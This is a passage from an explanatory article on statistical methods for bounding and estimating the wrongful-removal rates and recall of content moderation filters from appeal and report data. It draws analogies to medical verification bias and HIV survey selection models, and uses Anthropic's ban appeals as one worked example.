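None of these conditions concerns who appeals. If only confident English speakers appealed, the count would miss everyone else's wrongful removals, but the ones it included would still be wrongful. According to the paper, selection makes a bound loose but cannot reverse it. In the Reddit experiment, for example, the longer appeal form tripled the overturn rate but hardly changed the number of successful appeals, so the lower bound on mistakes hardly changed either.

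Agarwal and colleagues write ε for the share of reversals that were not real admissions of error, so that

wrongful removals ≥ (1 − ε) × reversals.

Suppose a platform declares in advance that at most 3% of its removals will be wrongful. It then removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. The target allowed 30,000 wrongful removals, so the platform missed it unless at least 17,000 of the reversed removals (36.2%) were correct. Under the paper's disclosure checklist, platforms should publish this break-even figure with any such finding so that readers can judge whether it is plausible.

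Agarwal and colleagues think the break-even figure will usually be high enough for a platform to act without measuring ε. The Medicare Advantage data are a reason for caution, because perhaps only 28 in every 61 reversals there exposed a real error. At that rate, 47,000 reversals would establish only about 21,600 wrongful removals, well within the target. A platform can measure ε by having reviewers reassess a sample of granted appeals under the original standard, without telling them the outcomes. An average ε across many policies could still be wrong for any one of them.

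The test can give an early warning, because later appeals can only add to the count. In the example, the platform would pass 30,000 reversals once about 64% of its eventual total had come in. If the total were going to be 150,000, it would pass 30,000 after 20%. The operator can also check the count every day without raising the risk of a false alarm, because the count doesn't rely on a random sample.

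A filter that passes the test may still be very bad. The running example's filter is wrong in 60% of its blocks, yet its 300 reversals would not contradict a promise to keep wrongful blocks below 5%. Even if reviewers had granted all 340 appeals, the minimum would have reached only 3.4%. Anthropic received appeals against about 3.5% of its bans in early 2026, so its appeal data could not have contradicted a 5% target either, however many of the bans were wrongful. Agarwal and colleagues recommend calculating in advance whether the data could contradict a target. For example, if only 2% of removals are eligible for appeal, the data cannot contradict a 3% target, and they want the platform to report the result as uninformative instead of clean.

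A platform can also pass the test by granting fewer appeals, which corrects no mistakes. If it defines accuracy as the share of decisions that nobody overturned, the test becomes circular, because the same number is both the target and the evidence. The opposite error, a false finding of fault, is most likely when the reversals come from the wrong group of decisions. For example, a table of restored posts may include both those restored on appeal and those restored in bulk after the platform withdrew a faulty classifier. Agarwal and colleagues would check for this before blaming the filter.

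### A ceiling on recall from confirmed reports

Reports give a minimum for missed harms in the same way. If someone reports a post that the filter let through, and a reviewer confirms that it broke the policy all along, the filter missed at least that one. This minimum gives a maximum for recall, the share of forbidden material that the filter caught:

recall ≤ correct removals / (correct removals + confirmed misses).

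Suppose a platform removed a million posts and later confirmed 140,000 misses from reports. Even if every removal was correct, recall was at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%. If 47,000 removals were found wrongful on appeal, at most 953,000 were correct, and the ceiling falls to 87.2%. A claim of 95% recall would be false in either case. With 953,000 correct removals, recall could reach 95% only if at least about 64% of the confirmed reports were not real misses, for example because the policy had changed since the original decision.

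The number of correct removals in this formula has to be an upper bound. Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which a filter makes 100 removals, all correct, and reports confirm five misses. True recall is 100 / 105, or 95.2%. If the estimate of correct removals from an audit happens to be only 95, the formula gives a "ceiling" of 95 / 100, or 95%, which is below the true value.

The count must also include all the forbidden content that the platform removed, whichever system removed it. If a second system had correctly removed another two million posts in the earlier example, the ceiling would be 3,000,000 / 3,140,000, or 95.5%, and the 95% claim could be true after all. Large platforms often have several such systems, including classifiers, periodic sweeps and account-level actions. If some removals shift from one system to another, the first system's ceiling can fall even though the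 platform catches as much as before.

When reports are scarce, as they are for AI assistants, the ceiling on recall is too high to be useful. The running example has 20 confirmed reports and at most 9,700 correct blocks, so the ceiling is 9,700 / 9,720, or 99.8%, although true recall is 80%.

### Why an audit's upper limit doesn't make a good alarm

Perhaps few platforms have declared a target that could be tested this way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to report how accurate their automated moderation was, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that it doesn't require a target set in advance. A platform without a target might instead compare its reversals with its own random audit. If the audit suggests that at most 65,000 removals were wrongful, and the platform has already reversed 80,000, something must be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues first built their check this way, then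 found that it almost never detects a bad filter.

Suppose 5% of a million removals are wrongful, and auditors check 1,000 at random. They would typically find about 50 errors and calculate an upper confidence limit of about 6.5%, or 65,000 wrongful removals. If the wrongful share rises to 20%, they would find about 200 errors, and the limit would rise to about 22.6%, or 226,000. The alarm goes off only when reversals exceed the limit. But genuine reversals can't exceed the true number of wrongful removals, which is 50,000 in the first case and 200,000 in the second. Each is below its limit, so the alarm doesn't go off in either case.

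The alarm goes off when the number of genuine reversals, L, exceeds the audit's upper limit, U, on the number of wrongful removals. L is never greater than the true number of wrongful removals, Q, so the alarm can go off only if Q also exceeds U, which means the audit's limit is too low. By design, this happens in at most 2.5% of audits, however good or bad the filter is, so the chance of an alarm is also at most 2.5%.

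An alarm is still worth investigating, because it suggests a fault in the measurement. The auditors may be too lenient, or the appeals and the audit may cover different sets of removals. But if auditors and appeal reviewers misread the policy in the same way, they will miss the same errors. A platform that runs the comparison on many groups of removals should also expect some alarms by chance. If each group has the maximum false-alarm rate of 2.5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% across 20 independent groups and 92% across 100.

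The audit is still useful on its own. In the example, its estimate rises from about 5% to about 20%, which is clear evidence that the filter has deteriorated. The reversals add nothing to that evidence. Comparing the reversals with the audit's central estimate instead of its upper limit could detect some real problems, but Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this would give a false alarm about half the time when the two true values are equal.

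### Estimating the mistakes that nobody appealed

In 2024, the legal scholar Sebastian Schwemer noted that complaints understate the number of errors because many people never complain, and suggested estimating the share of wrong decisions that are never overturned. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with their own method, which doesn't need such an estimate.

The estimated number of wrongful blocks depends almost entirely on the percentage that successful appeals reveal, which can't be learned from the appeals themselves. If the operator in the running example assumes that its 300 successful appeals reveal 5% of all wrongful blocks, it gets 300 / 0.05, or 6,000, which is correct. If it assumes 10%, it gets 3,000. For Anthropic's 42,000 overturned bans, 5% would imply 840,000 wrongful bans, or 7.4% of the total, while 50% would imply 84,000, or 0.7%.

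Schwemer also suggested reviewing random samples, which could show what percentage of wrongful decisions are reversed. In the Medicare audit, for example, insurers had reversed about a fifth of the wrongful denials within three months. But an operator with a random sample can estimate the wrongful share directly, without using appeals. The percentage reversed could still help estimate errors between audits, as long as people remain as likely to appeal and reviewers apply the same standards. The lower bound needs neither condition, but the operator can't use it to determine whether Anthropic's wrongful share was closer to 0.7% or 7.4%.

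### What one extra assumption adds

Wrongly blocked people probably have more reason to appeal than rightly blocked people. If they appeal at least as often, wrongful blocks are at least as common among appeals as among all blocks, so the overturn rate is an upper bound on the share of all blocks that are wrongful. The table shows how much this assumption about appeal rates helps in three cases, if every appeal is decided correctly.

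| | Lower bound | Upper bound without the assumption | Upper bound with it | True or audited share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Running example | 3% | 99.6% | 88% | 60% |
| Medicare Advantage denials, 2019 | 6.1% | 98.6% | 82% | 13% |
| Anthropic bans, January–June 2026 | 0.37% | 96.9% | 10.6% | unknown |

The assumption helps most when the overturn rate is low. For Anthropic, it would mean at least 89% of the bans were correct, a much stronger conclusion than the published counts alone can support. In the other two cases, the upper bound is still far above the true or audited share.

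Manski and Molinari (2020) made a similar assumption in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. Illinois had tested only about 0.5% of its population by 6 April 2020, so without further assumptions the bounds on the infection rate were more than 99 percentage points apart. Because tests went mainly to people with symptoms or known contact with an infected person, Manski and Molinari assumed that infection was no more common among untested people than among tested ones. This narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 51.7%.

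Their upper bound stayed high partly because they assumed that up to 40% of negative results could be wrong. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, pointed out that under this assumption the upper bound could never fall below 40%, even if every test came back negative. He instead assumed that the test detected at least 70% of infections among the people tested, and got much lower upper bounds.

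The same choice arises when reviewers might wrongly reject appeals. If up to 40% of Anthropic's rejected appeals deserved to succeed, the upper bound on wrongful bans would rise from 10.6% to 46%. If its reviewers granted at least 70% of the appeals that deserved to succeed, and no others, the bound would be 10.6% / 0.7, or 15%. The second assumption is easier to check, because Anthropic could slip bans it knows were wrongful into the reviewers' queue and count how many they overturn.

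Overly strict reviewers make the upper bound too low, and overly generous ones make the lower bound too high. If a company rejected every appeal, its overturn rate would be zero, and anyone who relied on the assumption would conclude that none of its bans were mistaken.

An easy appeals process gives a tighter upper bound, because more people with weak cases use it. If every granted appeal in the Reddit experiment had been a real mistake, the upper bound on wrongful bans would have been 11% for users who only had to send a message and 32% for those who had to fill in the form. Both bounds would be valid. TSPA notes that one-click systems attract many appeals with little chance of success. Some people also appeal just to vent. Software rated 115 of the 880 initial appeals in the Reddit experiment as toxic, according to Atreja and colleagues.

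The assumption fails if rightly blocked people appeal more often than wrongly blocked ones. Spammers who run thousands of accounts might appeal every ban automatically, while some wrongly blocked people are too embarrassed or afraid to appeal. Stoye says that stigma might keep infected people from getting tested, and that the assumption can also fail when testing is aimed at the wrong people. In Anthropic's case, if 1.8% of wrongly banned users and 3.9% of rightly banned users appealed, the true share of wrongful bans could be 20%, almost twice the supposed maximum.

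It can also fail when wrongly and rightly blocked people within each group appeal equally often. Suppose a platform blocks 5,000 posts in English, of which 10% are wrongful, and 5,000 in another language, of which 50% are wrongful. People appeal 10% of the English blocks but only 1% of the others, whether or not the block was wrongful, perhaps because the form is in English. The English appeals include 50 wrongful blocks out of 500, and the others include 25 out of 50, so the overall overturn rate is 75 / 550, or 14%. The true wrongful share is 30%. The overturn rate is lower because most appeals come from the language in which the filter works better.

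Averaging the two languages' separate overturn rates, as with the cybersecurity and biology blocks earlier, gives the correct upper bound of 30%. Outsiders can't make this correction for Anthropic's bans, because it publishes a single overturn rate covering safety, location, age and other violations. If people banned for safety violations seldom appeal and those banned over their location often do, 10.6% may be too low an upper bound, even if wrongly banned people in every category are more likely to appeal than rightly banned people.

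## When does reweighting the appealed cases give the right answer?

Reweighting averages the groups' overturn rates, weighting each by the group's number of blocks, as in the earlier example of cybersecurity and biology. It gives a single estimate, whereas bounds give only a range. If reviewers decide appeals correctly, the estimate is right, apart from chance variation, when every group has some chance of appealing and, within each group, wrongly and rightly blocked people are equally likely to appeal. The second condition is called the missing-at-random assumption.

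In this variant of the running example, paying users appeal ten times as often as free users, whether or not the block was a mistake.

| | Blocks | Wrongful blocks | Appeal rate | Appeals granted | Appeals rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Paying users | 2,000 | 1,800 (90%) | 10% | 180 | 20 |
| Free users | 8,000 | 4,200 (52.5%) | 1% | 42 | 38 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,000 (60%) | 2.8% | 222 | 58 |

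The raw overturn rate is 222 / 280, or 79%. It is too high because paying users receive 20% of the blocks but file 71% of the appeals. Weighting each group's overturn rate by its share of blocks gives 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 52.5% = 60%, which is the true rate.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that an estimate, unlike a bound, requires the people who appeal to resemble everyone who was blocked. With reweighting, they need only resemble the other blocked people in their own group. But the operator must know which group every block belongs to, including blocks nobody appealed. The operator can therefore group blocks by whether the account pays, which the logs record, but not by why the user made the request, which they don't.

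### The same correction in medicine

Doctors are more likely to order a definitive test when a first test suggests disease, which makes the first test seem better at finding disease than it is. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives the example of 487 emergency patients with chest pain who had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Only 78 then had angiography, an invasive test that shows whether the heart's arteries are narrowed. They were 50 of the 80 patients with a positive scan and 28 of the 407 with a negative one.

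Angiography found disease in 43 of the 50 and 15 of the 28. Among checked patients, the scan had therefore caught 43 of 58 cases, or 74%. Doctors call this figure sensitivity, and it corresponds to a filter's recall. In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a correction that applies each group's result to the whole group:

- Positive scans: 80 × 43/50 = 69 patients with disease.
- Negative scans: 407 × 15/28 = 218 patients with disease.

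The corrected sensitivity is 69 / 287, or 24%. The scan missed about three-quarters of the disease, not a quarter.

The correction doesn't change the scan's precision. Among checked patients with positive scans, 86% had the disease, and the correction applies that same rate to every positive scan. Similarly, the overturn rate would need no correction if every blocked user were equally likely to appeal. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that precision does become biased when doctors also use other information about the patient to decide whom to check. Differences between paying and free users bias the wrongful share in the same way.

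### Weighting each appeal

Inverse-probability weighting reaches the same answer one case at a time. If a block had a 1 in 100 chance of being appealed, its appeal stands for 100 blocks. The formula is

wrongful share = Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ) / Σ (1 / πᵢ),

where the sums run over the decided appeals, yᵢ is 1 if reviewers granted appeal i and 0 if they rejected it, and πᵢ is the chance that someone would appeal that block. In the example, the top line is 180 × 10 + 42 × 100 = 6,000 and the bottom line is 200 × 10 + 80 × 100 = 10,000.

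The two methods give identical results when πᵢ is the group's own appeal rate. Weighting is more useful when many facts matter. Twenty countries, ten topics and two kinds of account make 400 groups, more than the 280 appeals. The operator can instead fit a model, often a logistic regression, that estimates each block's chance of appeal from all these facts.

According to *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2007), reweighting comes from surveys, where researchers set the chances of selection. An operator also sets these chances in a random audit, but has to estimate them when it relies on appeals. If it estimates a group's appeal rate at 0.5% when the true rate is 1%, each of that group's appeals counts for twice as much as it should.

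The operator could also model which blocks are wrongful instead of which are appealed. It would use the appealed cases to estimate how often each kind of block is wrongful, apply those rates to all 10,000 blocks and average the results.

### Using both models

A doubly robust estimate starts from the predicted errors and uses the weighted appeals to correct them:

wrongful share = (1/N) × Σ [mᵢ + (aᵢ / πᵢ) × (yᵢ − mᵢ)].

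This sum runs over all N blocks. Here mᵢ is the predicted chance that block i is wrongful, and aᵢ is 1 if someone appealed the block and 0 otherwise, so an unappealed block contributes only its prediction.

Suppose the error model doesn't distinguish paying users from free users and predicts that 80% of all blocks, or 8,000, are wrongful. At that rate, reviewers would grant 160 of the paying users' 200 appeals and 64 of the free users' 80. They actually grant 180 of the paying users' appeals, and each of those appeals represents 10 blocks, so the extra 20 add 200 to the estimate. They grant only 42 of the free users' appeals, and each of those represents 100 blocks, so the shortfall of 22 subtracts 2,200. The final estimate is 8,000 + 200 − 2,200 = 6,000, which is correct even though the error model was wrong.

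The method also gives the right answer when the weights are wrong but the error model is right. If the model correctly predicts 90% and 52.5%, the appeals match its predictions in both groups, so there is nothing for the weights to correct. But if both are wrong, as when the operator predicts 80% for everyone and assumes that everyone appeals 2.8% of the time, the estimate is 79%, the same as the raw overturn rate.

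In practice, both models are usually at least slightly wrong. Kang and Schafer simulated this with a population whose true average was 210. Half the values were missing, and the rest averaged 200. The analyst saw only distorted versions of the relevant facts, so neither model could be exactly right, although standard checks on one sample showed few problems. The table shows the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight, over 1,000 samples of 1,000 cases each.

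| Method | Typical error | Median error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Predict the missing values | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 12.1 | 2.8 |
| Standard doubly robust estimate | 157 | 5.3 |

The doubly robust estimate's typical error was below 2 when either model was correct, but it did far worse than the simple prediction when both were wrong. Some other doubly robust versions did better, but none beat the prediction. Ridgeway and McCaffrey replied in *Comment* (2007) that doubly robust methods might have the advantage when the recorded facts interact strongly, for example if a filter makes mistakes in one language only on medical topics.

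### When a few appeals count for thousands of blocks

Kang and Schafer traced much of the trouble to a few very large weights. The example of paying and free users shows the same problem on a small scale. The 80 free users' appeals determine the estimate for 8,000 blocks, so a reviewer's decision on one of them changes the estimated overall wrongful share by one percentage point. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 51% to 69%. The operator has 280 decided appeals, but checking about 120 randomly chosen blocks would have given the same precision.

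If free users appealed only 0.05% of their blocks, they would file four appeals, each standing for 2,000 blocks. The estimated wrongful share would be 58% if reviewers granted two of them and 78% if they granted three.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found the same fragility in cancer screening. In their invented example, 400 of 500 patients have a normal scan and 40 of those 400 have a biopsy anyway. The corrected sensitivity is 77% if two of the 40 turn out to have cancer, and 87% if only one does. They also simulated screening 5,000 people and checking 10% of them, mostly those with high test results. The corrected measure of the test's accuracy was about as precise as one from a study of 100 fully checked patients. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time, so reporting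 an interval would not have warned readers adequately.

An operator can reduce this problem by capping the weights, but some of the bias then returns. If each free user's appeal counted for at most 50 blocks, the estimate in the example would be 65% instead of 60%. Dropping the appeals with the largest weights would be worse because, as Kang and Schafer note, they provide the best information about the cases nobody checked.

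### Blocks with no chance of appeal

Reweighting requires every kind of case to have some chance of being checked, which statisticians call the overlap condition. A block that nobody could have appealed can't be given a weight, because the formula would divide by zero. Users can't appeal a block they were never told about or one in a category that the platform excludes from appeals, and someone who has already left the service may never see the notice.

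Suppose the filter silently blocked 2,000 of the free users' 8,000 requests. Reweighting still works for the other 8,000 blocks and shows that 4,950 of them were wrongful. Anywhere from none to all of the 2,000 silent blocks could also be wrongful, so the overall wrongful share is between 49.5% and 69.5%.

The operator can compute that range only if it recorded which blocks were silent. Without that record, the calculation still runs with no visible error. Free users appear to appeal 0.75% of their blocks instead of 1%, so each of their appeals counts for 133 blocks, and the estimate assumes that silent blocks are wrongful at the same rate as the rest.

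Prostate screening shows how many cases such a gap can leave uncounted. Doctors usually recommended a biopsy only to men whose blood level of a protein called PSA was above a threshold. Cronin and Vickers re-examined a study of 6,691 men that had used the Begg–Greenes correction. Its figures implied that biopsies had found no cancer among the roughly 2,300 men under 60 with very low PSA. Cronin and Vickers used a different trial, in which men had biopsies whatever their PSA, to estimate that this group probably contained well over 100 cancers. They advise against publishing corrected figures for any PSA level at which nobody had a biopsy.

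Stronger assumptions can sometimes make up for missing data. *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) proves that researchers can recover some average treatment effects even when part of the population has no chance of entering the data. The proof requires the outcomes to follow particular smooth curves, so that the visible part of a curve determines the rest. Whether a block was wrongful is a yes-or-no question, so it has no such curve to extend.

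### Why a good fit can't confirm the assumption

Now suppose that rightly blocked users in each group appeal one fifth as often as wrongly blocked ones. Reviewers still grant 180 appeals from paying users and 42 from free users, but they reject only 4 and about 8. The overturn rates rise to 98% and 85%, and reweighting them gives 87%. This is closer to the true 60% than the raw 95% is, but still far too high.

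As before, the same appeals could have come from a much worse filter with answers missing at random. The table shows both situations.

| | True situation | Missing-at-random alternative |
|---|---:|---:|
| Paying users: wrongful share | 90% | 98% |
| Paying users: appeal rate, wrongful / correct blocks | 10% / 2% | 9.2% / 9.2% |
| Paying users: appeals granted / rejected | 180 / 4 | 180 / 4 |
| Free users: wrongful share | 52.5% | 85% |
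| Free users: appeal rate, wrongful / correct blocks | 1% / 0.2% | 0.62% / 0.62% |
| Free users: appeals granted / rejected | 42 / 8 | 42 / 8 |
| Overall wrongful share | 60% | 87% |

A model that predicts appeal rates of 9.2% for paying users and 0.62% for free users would fit the data perfectly in either case. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) prove in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for any model in which the chance of a check depends on the unknown answer, another model satisfies the missing-at-random assumption and fits the observed data equally well. The two models differ only in what they imply about the unchecked cases.

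The choice between such models can greatly change the estimates from the same data. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, analysed 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, of whom only 471 had angiography. The scan's estimated sensitivity was 97.5% among the patients who had angiography and 81.9% after the Begg–Greenes correction. A model that let the chance of angiography depend on the disease itself lowered it to 71.2% and raised the estimate of the scan's precision from 46% to 66%. For a filter, that change in precision would mean an estimated wrongful share of 34% instead of 54%.

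Assuming that answers are missing at random sometimes gives the better estimate. Molenberghs and colleagues discuss a survey taken a month before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia, in which many people answered "don't know". Analyses that assumed missing at random predicted that 88% or 89% of people would turn out and vote yes, while one that allowed for the chance of answering "don't know" to depend on people's real views predicted 78%. The actual figure was 88.5%, but the survey alone could not have shown which prediction was closer.

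The assumption that data are missing at random can be partly tested when at least two facts are incompletely recorded, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018). For instance, an operator might survey blocked users about why they made the request and get replies from some of them. If the appeals of people who replied succeeded more often than those of similar people who didn't, the survey answers and appeal outcomes could not both be missing at random. Equal success rates would not prove that they were. When the only missing fact is whether each block was wrongful, the assumption cannot be tested.

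Evidence about how people behave is therefore more useful than how well a model fits. In the Reddit experiment, Atreja and colleagues predicted each banned user's chance of a successful appeal and compared it with whether the user finished the longer form. By their fitted model, about 26% of users with no predicted chance of success would finish it, compared with about 49% of those with a 30% chance. An operator could adjust for this difference, because the prediction uses only recorded information, but not for anything else users knew about the strength of their own case.

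## What if wrongly blocked people appeal at a different rate from the rest?

When appeal rates differ in this way, very different filters can produce the same appeal counts. Each row of the table describes a filter that makes 10,000 blocks and gets 300 successful appeals and 40 failed ones, as in the running example.

| Selection ratio | Appeal rate, wrongful blocks | Appeal rate, correct blocks | Wrongful blocks | Wrongful share |
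|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 6.4% | 9,375 | 94% |
| 1 | 3.4% | 3.4% | 8,824 | 88% |
| 5 | 5% | 1% | 6,000 | 60% |
| 20 | 11% | 0.55% | 2,727 | 27% |
| 50 | 23% | 0.46% | 1,304 | 13% |

An operator that sees only the 340 appeals can't tell which row describes its filter. To narrow down the rows, it has to assume something about the selection ratio or collect evidence outside the ordinary appeals process.

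### From the overturn rate to the wrongful share

Suppose a filter makes W wrongful blocks and C correct ones, and people appeal a share *a* of the wrongful blocks and a share *b* of the correct ones. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, they grant *a*W appeals and reject *b*C. Dividing one by the other gives

granted / rejected = (W / C) × (*a* / *b*).

The left side is the odds of an overturn, W / C is the odds that a block is wrongful, and *a* / *b* is the selection ratio. Therefore

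odds of a wrongful block = odds of an overturn / selection ratio.

In the running example, the odds of an overturn are 300 to 40, or 7.5. Dividing by a selection ratio of 5 gives odds of 1.5 that a block is wrongful. That is three wrongful blocks for every two correct ones, so 60% of blocks are wrongful.

The ratio can only range from about 0.03 to 242.5, because neither group can appeal more than 100% of its blocks. At 242.5, people appeal every wrongful block, so the 300 successful appeals are the only mistakes. At about 0.03, they appeal every correct block, so only 40 blocks are correct. These extremes give the same worst-case bounds as before on the share of blocks that are wrongful, 3% and 99.6%.

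If appeal rates also vary between groups, the operator should apply the formula to each group separately. In the last version of the paying and free users example, the selection ratio was 5 in both groups. Dividing each group's overturn odds by 5 gives the correct wrongful shares, 90% and 52.5%, and a total of 60%. Dividing the combined odds by 5 gives 79%, which is too high because the selection ratio for both groups together is almost 13. The combined ratio is larger because paying users appeal more often and the filter also makes more mistakes with them.

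### When the ratio is below 1

If rightly blocked people appeal more often than wrongly blocked ones, the overturn rate underestimates the share of blocks that were wrong. This can happen when spammers' software appeals automatically while honest users leave. Suppose a platform bans 10,000 accounts, 3,000 of them wrongly. People appeal 2% of the wrongful bans and 10% of the correct ones, which makes 60 successful appeals and 700 failed ones. The overturn rate is 8%, but 30% of the bans were wrongful. The platform could discard appeals with identical wording, but that would change the ratio between the two appeal rates, and the platform wouldn't know the new ratio either.

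Ratios above 1 seem more likely when an appeal takes effort. In the Reddit experiment, the longer form raised the odds of a successful appeal from 48 / 390 to 42 / 89, a factor of 3.8. Because the experiment assigned users at random, the selection ratio was also about 3.8 times as high with the longer form, if moderators judged both sets of appeals alike. An operator that redesigns its appeal page therefore has to measure the ratio again.

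### How to report a sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis shows how an estimate changes across a range of assumptions. The operator in the running example could report a wrongful share of 88% if the selection ratio is 1, 60% if it is 5 and 27% if it is 20. It should choose the range before seeing the results and explain its choice, because otherwise it could pick whichever ratios make the filter look good.

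It should also report the uncertainty from the limited number of appeals. With 340 appeals and a ratio of exactly 5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 68%. More appeals would narrow that interval but wouldn't show whether 5 was the right ratio.

Readers who care about a particular target can use the break-even ratio, at which the filter would just meet it:

break-even ratio = odds of an overturn / odds at the target.

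For a wrongful share of 20%, the odds are 0.25, so the break-even ratio is 7.5 / 0.25, or 30. For a target of 5%, it is 142.5. To meet the 5% target, the filter could have made at most 500 wrongful blocks, so users would have had to appeal 60% of its mistakes but only 0.4% of its correct blocks. That is hard to believe when chatbot users can reword a request instead of appealing, so the filter has very probably missed the 5% target. Meeting the 20% target would require appeal rates of 15% and 0.5%, which is less implausible.

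For Anthropic's bans in early 2026, the break-even ratio for a 5% target is only about 2.2. So the bans could easily meet or miss that target, depending on how often wrongly banned people appeal compared with the rest.

### A ratio from Medicare Advantage

Few kinds of decision have both appeals data and a random audit, but the 2019 Medicare Advantage data include both. If every successful appeal exposed a real mistake, these data imply a selection ratio of about 29, with a range of 19 to 45 from the audit's confidence interval alone.

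The audit suggests that only 28 of every 61 reversals corrected a real mistake. If so, patients and doctors appealed 21% of wrongful denials and 5.4% of correct ones, and the ratio of those rates falls to about 4. The confidence interval around the 28 would allow ratios from about 1.5 to 21, even if the other figures were exact.

In the running example, a ratio of 4 would imply a wrongful share of 65%, and a ratio of 29 would imply 21%. The ratio of 29 includes the insurers' willingness to reverse correct denials, so it would suit only a company whose reviewers were equally willing to reverse correct blocks. The ratio of 4 is closer to a measure of who appeals. But doctors filed many of these appeals over expensive treatment, and there is little reason to expect chatbot users to behave the same way.

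### Randomly changing how easy it is to appeal

An operator can learn something about people who don't usually appeal by persuading some of them to appeal. Suppose it randomly shows half of the 10,000 blocked users the ordinary notice and the other half a prominent one with a one-click appeal. Each half contains about 3,000 wrongly blocked users and 2,000 correctly blocked ones.

| | Appeals granted | Appeals rejected | Overturn rate |
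|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary notice | 150 | 20 | 88% |
| Prominent notice | 600 | 200 | 75% |
| Difference | 450 | 180 | 71% |

The prominent notice produced 630 extra appeals, of which 71% succeeded. Among people who appeal only when it is easy, this success rate estimates the share who were wrongly blocked. Economists call the randomly assigned notice an instrument. The estimate is valid if the prominent notice doesn't discourage anyone who would otherwise have appealed, and if reviewers treat appeals from both groups alike.

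The experiment also tightens the worst-case bounds. Random assignment makes the wrongful share about the same in both halves, so the operator can use the half with more appeals. Of the 5,000 blocks in that half, 600 were successfully appealed and 200 were unsuccessfully appealed, so at least 12% and at most 96% were wrongful.

But the experiment provides no direct evidence about the 84% of people who saw the prominent notice and still didn't appeal. The 2024 paper *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* similarly uses repeated requests to complete a survey. Its proof identifies the average answers of people persuaded by an extra request, but does not establish how to extrapolate from them to the whole population.

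The Reddit form works as an instrument in the other direction, because it discouraged people who had already started an appeal. Comparing successful appeals in Atreja and colleagues' two groups suggests that only about 2% of the abandoned appeals would have succeeded, and probably no more than 8%. This estimate is valid only if the form didn't affect moderators' decisions, which is questionable because the form also gave them more information. It also covers only banned users who started an appeal, not the many who may never have tried.

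### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman's selection model, from the 1970s, extends such a comparison to people who never appeal. For a filter, it would consist of two equations:

- A user appeals if x′γ + zδ + u > 0.
- The block is wrongful if x′β + e > 0.

x stands for the recorded facts about the block, and z for something that affects appealing but is unrelated to whether the block was wrongful, such as the randomly chosen notice. The unrecorded influences are u and e, and the model estimates the correlation between them. If the correlation is positive, people with a stronger unrecorded tendency to appeal are more likely to have been wrongly blocked. The standard version assumes that u and e follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable form of the bell curve.

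Without z, only the assumed shape of the curve distinguishes the two equations. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) note in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* that this assumption identifies the model only weakly.

We still need the curve even if z is perfectly random. Heckman's model fits the notice experiment's four counts exactly, but estimates a wrongful share of about 37% instead of the true 60%. The wrongful share fell from 88% among the most willing appellants to 71% among more reluctant ones, so the model predicts a further fall to about 30% among people who ignore even the prominent notice. The true share in that group is 57% in this example. A different curve could fit the same four counts and give the right answer, but the data would give no reason to choose it.

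Most of the real tests of this model come from HIV surveys, in which some people refuse a blood test. Researchers often use the interviewer's identity as z, because a persuasive interviewer can get more people to agree but can't change whether they have HIV. If people with HIV are more likely to refuse, the most persuasive interviewers should find a higher share of positive tests. The model uses this pattern to estimate the HIV rate among people who refused the test.

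The correction can be large. *Validation, Replication, and Sensitivity Testing of Heckman-Type Selection Models* (Clark and Houle, 2014) reproduced an earlier finding that it raised the estimated HIV rate among Zambian men in 2007 from 12.3% to about 20%. The paper also found that a small correction seems to have been right in Lesotho, where the model changed the estimate by only 0.3 percentage points. The share of men tested there rose from 71% in 2004 to 88% in 2009, but the measured HIV rate stayed at about 19%, which suggests that the men missing from the first survey were not very different. This evidence is indirect because the true rate could also have changed in those five years.

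Palma, Marra and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates*, compared several methods in seven African countries. These were their results for men in Tanzania:

| Method | Estimated HIV rate |
|---|---:|
| Tested men only | 3.3% |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 3.8% |
| Filling in missing results from recorded facts | 5.4% |
| Heckman-type selection model | 7.9% |
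| Worst-case bounds | 2.7% to 20.1% |

Every estimate lies within the bounds, and there was no independent measurement to show which was closest to the true rate. The selection model raised men's rates most in Tanzania and Lesotho, by 4.6 percentage points each. But Palma and colleagues found no significant link between an interviewer's success in getting consent and the share of positive tests in four countries, including these two, so the large corrections there may come more from the curve the model assumes than from differences between interviewers.

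Incentives to take part are another choice of z, though the resulting estimates can be imprecise. *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* used gift vouchers as z for a survey in which 27% of tested women had HIV. The vouchers had not been explicitly randomised, so the correction assumes that getting one was unrelated to having HIV. The corrected estimate was 33% with the usual normal curve, with a confidence interval from 23% to 42%, and 39% with another curve. Assigning incentives at random makes it safer to assume that they are unrelated to the outcome being measured. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) randomly varied the reminders and rewards in a survey of professors at 158 US institutions to apply Heckman's correction.

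### Pattern-mixture models

Heckman's model describes how the chance of an appeal depends on whether the block was wrongful. A pattern-mixture model instead describes how unappealed blocks differ from appealed ones. In the simplest version, the operator assumes that the odds of a wrongful block are lower by some factor among unappealed blocks than among appealed ones. In the running example, the true factor is 5.2, close to the selection ratio of 5. The two are close whenever people appeal only small shares of both the wrongful and the correct blocks.

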